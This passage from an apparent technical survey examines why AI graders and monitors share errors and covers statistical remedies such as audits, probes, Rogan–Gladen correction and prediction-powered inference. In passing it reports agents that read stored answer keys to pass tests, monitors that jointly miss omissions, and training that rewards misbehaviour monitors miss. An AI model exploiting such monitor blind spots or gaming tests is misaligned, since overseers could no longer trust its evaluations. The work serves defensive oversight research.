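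*Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes a similar limit for leaderboards. Errors in the top model's favour usually inflate its lead. In a simulated leaderboard of 20 models, adding graders reduced this inflation only to a floor set by the errors the graders shared.

Training a model against graders can also amplify the blind spots they share, as Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found.

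### Discounting correlated graders

If graders repeat one another, giving the repeated opinions less weight seems natural. Kohli tried three ways of combining the nine votes and also discusses CARE, a method Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025 to account for hidden influences shared by several graders.

| Method | What it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | Errors that are independent once the true label is known | Closed 10.5% of the gap to independent voting on AlphaNLI, but lost 1.3 points on MNLI |
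| Weighting by accuracy | Labels from similar cases | Gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere |
| Weighting by error correlation | Enough labels to estimate every pairwise correlation | Closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench, but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI |
| CARE | Shared influences that can be separated from true quality | Up to 25% less aggregation error in Zhao and colleagues' tests, according to Kohli, who did not test it |

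The loss from Dawid–Skene is unsurprising because latent class models of this kind count shared errors as evidence of accuracy. Weighting by accuracy made almost no difference because the graders were about equally accurate and often wrong on the same items.

Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent opinion from about 2.2 effective votes, and that CARE faces the same limit. This is too strong as a general claim, because effective votes describe a simple average, and other combinations can sometimes remove a shared error. If one grader overrates long answers by 2 points and another overrates them by 1 point, doubling the second grader's score and subtracting the first's removes the bias, however closely their errors are correlated, because 2(q + 1) − (q + 2) = q, where q is the true quality.

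This only works if the bias affects the graders to different degrees and the developer knows how strongly it affects each one. If both graders overrate long answers by the same amount, every weighted average of their scores does too. The subtraction also magnifies each grader's random errors. If these are independent and equally large, the combined score has ten times the error variance of a simple average. That may be why weighting by correlation helped on one of Kohli's datasets and did harm on another.

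Without labels, a statistical method can detect that a common factor makes several graders' scores rise and fall together, but it can't determine from the scores alone whether that factor is answer quality or a shared bias toward longer answers. Any method that discounts correlated graders has to settle this by assumption or with some labelled cases. If the assumption is wrong, the method will discount the graders' agreement about quality and leave their shared bias in the scores.

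### Peer review by eight models

Labelling sentence pairs is a narrow task, and models might differ more when they write long assessments. Wei, Mueller and colleagues (*Second Opinions or Echoes?*, 2026) tested this on 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. They had up to eight models from different families review each paper and compared the results with the conferences' records.

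A single model's score agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another person's did. But the eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's, and their combined reviews left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

Discussion did not correct the shared errors. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026). In a separate test, nine models each decided whether to accept papers. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Some of that difference is expected, because the conferences had based their decisions on those human reviews.

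Wei, Mueller and colleagues then tried six remedies, including a more varied set of models, reminders about weaknesses the reviews had missed, and instructions not to conform. None of them both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores, though a remedy may have done one without the other. A developer needs both because graders can become less correlated by making more random mistakes.

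Human judgments are an imperfect standard here. The NeurIPS conference has twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees, and *Decision System Engineering* reports a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.59 between the committees' average scores. As with the résumé ratings, mistakes in the human scores would make the models' errors look more correlated than they were.

The measure of missed weaknesses also leaves out problems that only the models noticed, many of which may be real. CMU's Paper Reviewer project found that 82% to 86% of the points raised by three AI reviewers were factually correct, compared with 92% for the top-rated human reviewers and 79% for the lowest-rated. The AI reviewers overlapped with one another far more than the human reviewers did. Together they commented on most of the things that people had criticised, but made only about half of the same specific criticisms.

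### Pooling reports instead of voting

Using several models is more useful when each one searches for problems and a person can check whatever any of them finds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested frontier models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93.

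A majority vote would have lost much of this gain, because it discards any error that only one system detects. Pooling keeps those errors, but it also keeps every false alarm, and Litvak did not measure false alarms. If eight monitors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless transcripts, together they could flag up to 8%, which is more than a developer with millions of transcripts and few reviewers could check.

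All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. Seven is a small sample, but the pattern is plausible because a deletion leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong. Monitors may similarly miss things an agent failed to do, such as running a required test or reporting a problem. Adding more systems of the same kind would probably not help much with such errors.

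### What unlabelled answers can rule out

All the measurements so far needed the correct answers. In *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) asks how much a developer can learn from a set of classifiers' answers without knowing which are correct. The method lists every possible set of scores and discards those that contradict the observed answers. For example, a classifier that flagged 50 of 1,000 items can't have correctly flagged 60.

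Three counts describe a classifier's performance on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no items: how many items are truly bad, how many of those it got right, and how many harmless items it got right. These counts have 167,668,501 possible combinations. Counting how many items the classifier flagged reduces this to about a quarter of a million, which still include both very good and very bad performance. Corrada-Emmanuel gives an exact solution for three classifiers, but it requires their errors to be independent.

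The same algebra is more useful to a developer who has already measured each model's accuracy. For yes-or-no verdicts, rearranging the earlier disagreement formula gives

J = (p_M + p_R − D) / 2

A developer can estimate p_M and p_R, the two models' error rates, from a small labelled sample, and D, the rate at which the models disagree, from any amount of unlabelled data of the same kind. The developer can then calculate J, the rate of shared errors, without finding and labelling those errors. Any mistake in the two error rates carries over into J, so the method works poorly when errors are rare and the labelled sample contains only a handful.

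### Pairs of opposite claims

Gorbett and colleagues get extra information by asking each model about two opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and a program can detect this without checking the arithmetic. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. Gorbett and colleagues call the rate at which this happens the consistency floor, because the models must accept the same false claim at least that often.

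In their worked example, two models judge 100 such pairs. Both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim, so the true rate of shared errors is 10% and the consistency floor is 6%.

In the other 4 pairs, the models don't both contradict themselves. If each accepts that 61 is larger than 72 and rejects that it is smaller, their answers are consistent but wrong. Gorbett and colleagues call such an error a flip. Without labels, a shared flip looks the same as a shared correct answer, because the same verdicts would be correct if the other claim were true. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no calculation from the unlabelled verdicts can raise the floor without an added assumption, such as independent errors. The only upper limit is the rate at which both models accept a common claim, which was usually well over half and so ruled out very little.

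The researchers tested the floor with 15 open-weight models of 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Using the models' raw answers, the floor exposed 71% to 98% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. These results were inflated because the models tended to answer yes to everything, which produces many contradictions. When the researchers raised the threshold for a yes to correct for this, the floor exposed 30% to 78%. On the three harder datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted at the higher threshold were false, and the floor could certify only 2% to 11%.

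A low floor is therefore not evidence that two models share few errors. Training a model to answer opposite claims consistently turns its contradictions into flips, which lowers the floor even if the model makes just as many mistakes. The floor is a good check for one kind of failure, and it should work best on models that haven't had this training.

Using it on monitors would require a person or another model to write opposite claims about each transcript, for example that the agent had permission to delete a file and that it didn't. If both claims in a pair could be true, or both false, accepting both would no longer prove an error. Gorbett and colleagues tested short claims from existing datasets, not agent transcripts. A monitor that overlooks a deletion would probably judge both claims consistently, and if two monitors overlooked it, there would be no contradiction to find.

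### Reading internal states

A model's internal state sometimes contains information that is missing from its answer, so two models might give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether activation probes would reveal such differences. They compared each model's yes-or-no answers with a probe's verdicts on the same claims, adjusting the answers so that both methods accepted the same share of claims. They then divided the rate of shared errors into the part expected from independent errors and the part added by correlation.

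| Share of false claims that both accept | Models' answers | Mass-mean probes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Total | 13.3% | 9.1% |

Almost all of the improvement is in the first row, which depends only on accuracy. The error correlation was 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the answers, so it did not fall. A second kind of probe, based on logistic regression, also reduced shared errors overall, but its error correlation was clearly higher than that of the answers.

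The comparison slightly favours the probes, because the researchers trained them on labelled claims but gave the models no examples. A developer would need labels to get the same benefit. Probes halved the rate of shared errors on a dataset of common misconceptions but made almost no difference on simple factual statements.

Probes also made the remaining shared errors harder to detect. Because the researchers had trained them on both claims of each pair, a probe's outputs for the two claims seldom contradicted each other. On the three harder datasets, the consistency floor revealed only 5% to 39% of the probes' shared errors.

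### Choosing a second model from another family

In the benchmark results of Gorbett and colleagues, models from different families had less correlated errors than models from the same family, but they shared almost as many errors. The researchers checked whether a flaw in the comparison had hidden a larger benefit from using different families. Two of the five families contained only one model each, so those two models could appear only in cross-family pairs. They were less accurate than average, which made cross-family pairs look worse.

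Leaving them out equalised the accuracy of the two groups but hardly changed the result. With logistic probes, the rate of shared errors was 8.4% both within and across families. With mass-mean probes, a difference of about one point remained, but it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared only models of similar size. Their full data rule out an average benefit of more than 1.8 points with either probe.

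Zinner grouped models by which ones failed together, then checked whether the groups matched the developers' model families. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance, the result was 0.012 for 127 models from six families and −0.071 in a newer test of ten models. Developers therefore can't assume in advance that family will matter, although it does seem to for some monitors. Apollo Research found clear resemblances among Claude models and between two GPT models.

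It is safer to measure how many errors a particular pair of models shares, using labelled cases that resemble those the monitor will see. The resemblance has to be fairly close, because two models that seem independent on ordinary transcripts may fail together on unusual ones. When Zinner gave models severely conflicting instructions, joint failures became about 4.3 times as common.

### Finding shared errors among the agreements

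Disagreements between two models can't reveal errors they share, so a developer could look for suspicious agreements instead. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector that uses both models' internal states to rank the claims both accept by how likely they are to be false. People can then review the most doubtful claims first.

The detector worked fairly well on new claims from the dataset it was trained on. With mass-mean probes, its average AUC was 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Reviewing the top 10% of its list would have uncovered 78% of the shared errors on simple factual statements.

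The detector's performance fell sharply on datasets it was not trained on, where the average AUC was between 0.64 and 0.66. For the simple factual statements, the share of errors in the top 10% dropped from 78% to 38%. On the dataset of common misconceptions, 40% of the top-ranked claims were shared errors, compared with 36% of all the agreed claims, so the detector was barely better than random selection. With mass-mean probes, it did worse than chance in about one in six combinations of models and dataset. A developer who trained such a detector on one kind of transcript and used it on another could send reviewers to the wrong cases.

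Comparing the two models added nothing. A detector that used only the better model did slightly better than one that used both. Ordinary logistic probes, trained to tell true claims from false ones rather than to find shared errors, did better still, with an AUC of 0.90. Using a more accurate reader was the most effective way to find the errors that two weak readers shared.

A simpler score needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. It ranks an agreement as doubtful if either probe was close to its threshold between true and false. This score had an AUC of 0.77 with logistic probes and 0.71 with mass-mean probes, and it was more reliable on new data than the trained detector. If reviewers had checked the 10% of agreements ranked most doubtful, about 23% of those agreements would have been shared errors, compared with 10% in a random sample. The score helps reviewers find shared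 errors, but those that both models make with confidence will be near the bottom of the list.

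## Remedies that bring in evidence from outside the models

Developers can find the errors that two models both make confidently only by having people check a random sample of the cases where the models agree, or by using evidence that doesn't come from a model's judgment.

### Random audits of agreements

In a random audit, people label a random sample of the cases on which the monitor and the reference model agree. If a share p of the agreements are shared errors, the chance that a sample of n cases contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A developer who audits 300 agreements and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that shared errors make up less than 1% of all agreements. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires auditing 3,000 agreements and finding no errors.

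An audit can work well when shared errors are fairly common. In the earlier example of 1,000 transcripts, 20 of the 947 agreements were shared errors. An audit of 100 agreements would find two of them on average, and would find none about 11% of the time.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, applied the rule of three to the automatic quality check on an agent that takes food and drink orders. An analyst read 100 conversations and confirmed 23 defects, but the check had flagged none of the conversations. The rule therefore puts the upper limit on the check's catch rate at 3/23, or 13%. In a set of 220 conversations, the model behind the check wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the check passed all 220 because it reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this fault, whereas a human audit covers the whole system.

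Audits take a lot of labor when harms are rare. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, and a developer audits 3,000 transcripts that both models judged harmless and finds no harm. Harmful transcripts could still make up 0.1% of all the transcripts both models judged harmless, so the developer can't rule out that both models miss every harmful one. Showing that they jointly miss less than a tenth of the harmful transcripts would take about 30,000 audits, all finding no harm. At ten minutes each, that is 5,000 hours of reading, or nearly three years' work for one person.

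Stratified sampling makes better use of the reviewers' time. The developer divides the transcripts the models agree on into groups, samples the riskier groups more heavily, and weights the results by the size of each group. Suppose two models agree that 100,000 transcripts are harmless, but 100 of these are shared misses. The agent handled passwords or changed a live system in 5,000 of the transcripts, which include 80 of the misses. Reviewing 1,000 transcripts at random would uncover one miss on average. Reviewing 500 from this group and 500 from the rest would uncover about eight, and would reduce the standard error of the estimated total number of misses by about a third.

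Stratifying helps much less with showing that the larger group is safe. If reviewers find nothing in 500 of its 95,000 transcripts, the miss rate could still be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three, which is 570 missed transcripts. The method also depends on the developer guessing correctly where the risk lies.

### Correcting many model labels with a few true ones

Besides exposing individual errors, an audit gives the developer a small set of true labels, which can correct estimates based on a much larger set of model labels. One method comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. If a share θ of cases are truly bad, a monitor with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp flags a share

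p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The monitor in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and it flagged 12.5% of transcripts. The formula gives (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 10%, the true share of harmful transcripts.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes this correction for graders and estimates sensitivity and specificity from a separate calibration set. The labels in that set have to be correct. If they came from the reference model, the monitor's sensitivity would appear to be 83.3% and its specificity 96.1%, and the formula would give 10.8%, the share that the reference model flagged.

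Small errors in the calibration can change the corrected figure substantially. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether two reviewers had made similar points about a paper. In a calibration set, the model correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If such a model called 10% of all pairs similar, the corrected figure would be 8.1%. If it had made one mistake on the dissimilar pairs instead of three, the corrected figure would be 10.4%. If it called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the formula would return a negative number.

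*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is also unstable when the denominator is close to zero, meaning the monitor is barely better than chance. The correction does not help when a monitor never flags anything. Zhang and colleagues point out that their check's flag rate of zero gives a corrected estimate of zero or less, despite the 23 confirmed defects.

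The correction also assumes that a grader's error rates are the same for every model it grades, and shared errors violate this assumption. Goel and colleagues found that graders are more lenient towards models that resemble them, so a developer who calibrates a grader on one model's answers and reuses the result for a model more similar to the grader will overrate the second model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) extends the approach to graders whose accuracy varies between kinds of output.

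Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced, avoids the assumption by measuring the bias afresh for each model:

estimate = average model label on the large set + average of (true label − model label) on the small set

Suppose a monitor agrees with its reference model on 94.7% of 50,000 transcripts, and people then label 500 of those transcripts chosen at random. Both models were wrong on 10 of the 500, which the developer had counted as correct answers by the monitor. Only the reference model was wrong on another 4, which the developer had counted as monitor errors. The correction is (4 − 10)/500, or −1.2 percentage points, which lowers the estimate of the monitor's accuracy to 93.5%. The new estimate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, compared with 2.2 points using the 500 human labels alone.

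Poor model labels don't bias this estimate, but they can make it less precise. *PPI++* (2023) gives unhelpful labels less weight, so the estimate is essentially never worse than one based on the true labels alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds the condition that the model's labels must be independent of the data used for the correction. A developer who used the same 500 transcripts to adjust the reference model's prompt would break this condition.

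The 500 transcripts also have to be a random sample of all transcripts. If people reviewed only the disagreements, they would find the 4 cases that count in the monitor's favour but miss the 10 that count against it, which is the flaw in discrepant analysis.

### How many true labels a model can save

In Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, the central result is a limit on how much any such correction can achieve. Let r be the correlation between whether the monitor is right and whether it agrees with the reference model. Even with unlimited model labels, n true labels can be worth no more than

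n / (1 − r²)

true labels used on their own. No unbiased method can do better if the labelled cases are a random sample and the method uses only the verdicts. Applying the formula to the monitors from the earlier examples shows how shared errors reduce the benefit.

| | True accuracy | Agreement with the reference | Most that 1,000 true labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor in the first example | 93.5% | 94.7% | 2,300 |
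| Monitor A | 98.5% | 97.1% | 1,470 |
| Monitor B | 97.8% | 99.8% | 1,100 |

Monitor B agrees with the reference model on 20 of the 22 transcripts that B gets wrong, so their agreement gives almost no information about whether B is right. B looks best when the monitors are compared by agreement, but it is also the monitor for which the reference model saves the fewest human labels.

Dorner and colleagues prove that r² can't exceed one half when the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades. The grader's labels can then save at most half of the true labels a developer would otherwise need. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly and a grader's verdicts are also right 95% of the time. In the best case for the developer, the grader rejects all the wrong answers, which are 5% of the total, and wrongly rejects correct answers that make up another 5%. Half of its rejections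 are then mistaken, and 1,000 true labels combined with the grader's verdicts are about as informative as 1,900 true labels alone.

A more accurate grader raises the limit. If the grader makes a fraction ε of the graded model's mistakes, the limit is 2/ε, so a grader with a tenth of the mistakes could in principle make each true label as useful as 20.

Actual savings were usually smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies, the savings factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's probabilities instead of its firm verdicts helped somewhat. These models are old, but the theorem does not depend on which models a developer uses.

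The theorem allows larger savings when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, since a grader can then be more accurate than the model it grades. Monitors find this condition hard to meet when misbehaviour is rare, because their error rate must be lower than the agent's rate of misbehaviour. If an agent behaves well in 99.9% of transcripts and the developer wants to estimate that figure, a monitor that is wrong about more than one transcript in 1,000 is still subject to the limit.

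Developers should allow for errors in model labels when they plan a study. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), researchers who treat model labels as true ones overestimate their chance of detecting an effect and collect too few human labels. The paper provides formulas for how many human labels they need.

### Correcting fourteen validators

*Beyond Consensus* (October 2025) tested a correction of this kind on models with severe shared errors. Fourteen validators checked comments that language models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a validator could have high overall accuracy while rejecting almost nothing.

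Changing the voting rule helped a little. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of invalid comments, while a rule that rejected any comment with at least four objections rejected 30.9%. But no voting rule could catch the 26% that all fourteen models missed.

The researchers then used human labels to estimate the validators' error rates and the accuracy of each model that had written feedback. The calculation uses the same relation as the Rogan–Gladen correction, so it also assumes that a validator's error rates don't depend on which model's work it checks. People had labelled the feedback from six models. When the researchers calibrated on five of them, their estimate of the sixth model's accuracy was off by 1.2 percentage points on average. With no human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points.

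The 1.2 points are less impressive than they look, because five of the six models had accuracies between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing that each model matched the average of the other five would have been off by 2.3 points. The human labelling was also slow, taking an estimated 200 hours for five of the six sets.

Like the other corrections, this one improves an estimate of how many comments are invalid without identifying which ones. That is enough for comparing models or reporting a rate of misbehaviour, but it does not help a developer stop a particular harmful action that every monitor has approved.

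### Checks that do not rely on a model's opinion

Some evidence can settle individual cases without people having to label them one by one. Each kind has its own gaps.

| Source of truth | What it can settle | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Whether a monitor catches a known case | Kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant |
| Executable tests | Whether a program gives the required results | Behaviour that the tests don't exercise |
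| Formal proof checkers | Whether every step of a proof is valid | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended |
| Later outcomes | Whether a forecast came true or a change caused a failure | Actions that never happened and harms that nobody noticed |
| Source documents | Whether a text matches its source | Mistakes in the source and facts missing from it |

Planting misbehaviour in transcripts is the most direct way to measure shared misses. A developer can run both the monitor and the reference model on these transcripts and count how often both miss it. The result applies to real misbehaviour only if the planted cases resemble it, and cases written by a language model may be unusually easy for other language models to recognise.

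Wahi planted a different kind of case, called a "canary", to catch cheating. No honest agent can pass a canary, so a perfect score is evidence that the agent has found the answers somewhere. Wahi added canaries after agents read stored answer keys and passed every test, although their true pass rate was 68%. Wahi's system also prevents the model that reviews proposed changes from approving any change that fails a mechanical check.

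Mechanical checks are only as reliable as the data and rules they use. In another of Wahi's examples, software that loaded human decisions about contracts reversed some of them. An automatic optimizer then deleted correct rules from its instructions to match the corrupted labels. The loading software caused this, not a model's opinion or a human mistake, and a program that compared answers with the labels would have reported an improvement.

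Formal proof checkers such as Lean accept a proof only if each step follows from fixed rules, so they reject arguments that are persuasive but invalid. They are useful for mathematics and some software, but few questions about an agent's conduct have a formal statement to prove. Somebody would first have to define what counts as, say, exceeding the user's permission, and the checker would not detect an error in that definition.

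Later outcomes cover a wider range of questions, but developers have to wait for them. These outcomes also reveal a monitor's misses but not its false alarms. If the monitor approves a change that then brings down a server, the developer learns of the miss. If it blocks the change, nobody finds out whether the server would have failed.

### Showing the grader the source

Two graders can make the same mistake because neither has the information needed to avoid it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer. A grader given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When it was also given the passages, it found that one of them included a price range.

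In the main experiment, from October 2026, three models looked for errors in 300 answers that people had already annotated, once with the source passages and once without. Their F1 scores combine the share of the marked errors that a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. The frontier model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.217 without the source, while a cheaper, mid-tier model scored 0.336 with it.

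On a second dataset of 1,100 claims, the graders' balanced accuracy without the source document was between 0.565 and 0.587, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. With the document, it was between 0.775 and 0.795. The choice of model made far less difference than the document did, even though the most expensive of the three models cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

Outside evidence has to suit the question and the task. When Kumar and colleagues gave a grader the passages for a different question, its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. When the task was to check summaries of news articles, placing a correct reference summary beside the original article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, apparently because the grader objected to true sentences that the reference summary left out. A reference answer did help on questions with a single correct answer.

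Length also limited the benefit of supplying the source. For summaries of long documents, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.689 to 0.700. In a separate test on shorter material, the three source sentences closest to each claim, 11% of the text, let the grader find nearly as many errors as the full source did, with slightly more false alarms. A developer with very long transcripts might get more from selecting the relevant evidence than from supplying everything, but an automatic selection step could leave out the same evidence for every grader and so introduce a new shared error.

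The researchers also gave the graders' complaints to the system that had written the answers, which then revised them. They scored the revisions with programs and answer keys because a second grader might make the same errors as the first and count them as improvements. On a test of following instructions, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70% after feedback from a grader that had not seen the instructions. Telling the system to revise its work without any feedback raised the share from 84% to 87%, and giving it a correct list of its failures raised it to 90%.

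Kumar and colleagues did not measure whether the source document made different graders' errors less correlated. The document should remove mistakes caused by missing information, but two graders may still misread the same passage in the same way. For a monitor of coding agents, the equivalent of a source document would be a server log or a record of what the user had authorised. The falsified records in the attack on Hugging Face showed that this evidence has to come from somewhere the agent can't alter.

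### Errors in human labels

Human labels are also an imperfect reference for validating a monitor. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) had a Gemini model sort other models' explanations of their decisions into categories. Two people independently sorted 90 of the explanations without seeing the model's labels. The model agreed with one person on 67.8% of them and with the other on 81.1%, while the two people agreed with each other on 82.2%. A developer who used only the second person as a reference would have concluded that the model was about as reliable as a human annotator.

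Together, these figures imply that the monitor contradicted both people on 13 to 15 of the 74 explanations they agreed on. On the 16 explanations where the two people disagreed, the monitor agreed with the second person 12 to 14 times and with the first at most twice. Perhaps the second person understood the categories better, or perhaps that person and the monitor misread them in the same way, and we can't tell which from their agreement.

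Tafveez chose the 90 explanations so that every category the monitor had used appeared, which made rare categories more common than in the full data. The percentages therefore don't estimate the monitor's overall accuracy. On an easier sorting task, in which nearly all explanations belonged to one category, the monitor matched one person on 94.4% of explanations and the other on 92.2%, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.64.

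Lagonsin (2026) describes Google's advice on auditing graders in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Google similarly recommends chance-corrected measures over raw agreement. It also suggests using the consensus of at least two models to spot declining quality without immediate human review, but that consensus would miss any fault the models share.

Human annotators also miss defects. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators separately read 80 conversations with the ordering agent. One found 15 defects and the other found 9, with 8 in common. If their misses were independent, this overlap would suggest that both missed only about one more defect. But people tend to notice the same obvious problems, so the true number could well be higher.

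Missed errors weaken a random audit. If reviewers recognise only 60% of the shared errors they read, finding none in 300 cases gives an upper limit of about 1.7% on the shared error rate, not 1%. Having two people read each case would help, but less than if their misses were independent.

Reviewers who see a model's verdict, as in the earlier study of instruction files, may also follow it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. No statistical correction based on their labels could remove the errors they copied. Hiding the verdict is a simple precaution, but reviewers can often infer it, for example when their queue contains only flagged transcripts. Mixing in unflagged transcripts at random would hide the verdict better and supply some of the cases needed for an audit of agreements.

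### Experts who can only rule answers out

For some tasks, no single person knows enough to give the correct label. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use the example of a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient but can rule out heart disease. They call this kind of judgment a complementary label, because it identifies a wrong answer instead of the right one.

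Their method applies to questions with K possible answers and one expert for each answer. For every question, the developer picks an expert at random and asks whether that expert's answer is correct. When the expert says no, the developer checks whether the AI system had avoided the rejected answer. A system that is right always avoids it. A system that is wrong avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1), because it could have chosen any of the K − 1 wrong answers and the expert ruled out only one. If the system avoids the rejected answer on a share q of questions, its estimated accuracy is

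accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the rejected answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Each complementary label carries less information than an ordinary one, so a developer needs more of them for an equally precise estimate. At 70% accuracy, that means almost four times as many complementary labels as ordinary ones with four options, and more than twelve times as many with ten.

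The formula requires the expert to be chosen at random. Hospitals naturally send patients to the specialist whose field looks most relevant. If experts were chosen this way, they would mostly rule out tempting wrong answers, which an AI system is also more likely to choose, and the formula would underestimate the system's accuracy.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing benchmarks, including questions in finance and medicine. It could help monitors that must identify which of several kinds of failure occurred, since a database specialist and a security specialist could each rule out failures in their own field. It doesn't help with yes-or-no verdicts, because ruling out one verdict is the same as giving the other.

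### Comparing versions of a model over time

Developers sometimes need to know only whether a model has become worse since its last update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that an imperfect grader can answer this question if it judges both versions the same way, because its constant errors cancel.

The equation behind the Rogan–Gladen correction shows how far this works. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, then

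change in flag rate = (Se + Sp − 1) × true change

False alarms inflate both readings but cancel when the developer compares them. The measured change is in the right direction but smaller than the real one. With the earlier monitor's 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a rise in misbehaviour from 10% to 14% would raise the flag rate from 12.5% to 15.5%, which is three quarters of the real increase.

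Kaplan tested the approach on two small open models by training them on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Two samples from the same unchanged model showed no measurable difference, as they should. With 30 questions on a given trait, the method could detect changes of about 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings. Most of the noise came from variation in the models' answers rather than from the grader, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better grader would have.

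The method can't detect a change that the grader misses entirely, or one that the test conditions suppress. After training on advice that was 75% harmful, one model shifted by 1.2 points on questions about self-interested behaviour when it reasoned before answering, but by 30.4 points with its reasoning switched off. The comparison could also fail if a model recognises the test and behaves differently.

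An update can also change how well the monitor detects misbehaviour, and then the errors no longer cancel. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of transcripts both before and after an update, but its new misbehaviour is subtler and the monitor's sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%. The flag rate drops from 12.5% to 8.5%, and the developer sees an improvement that didn't happen. The risk is greater if the developer has trained the agent against the same monitor, since the training rewards misbehaviour that the monitor misses. A small random audit of each version would show whether the monitor's error rates had changed.
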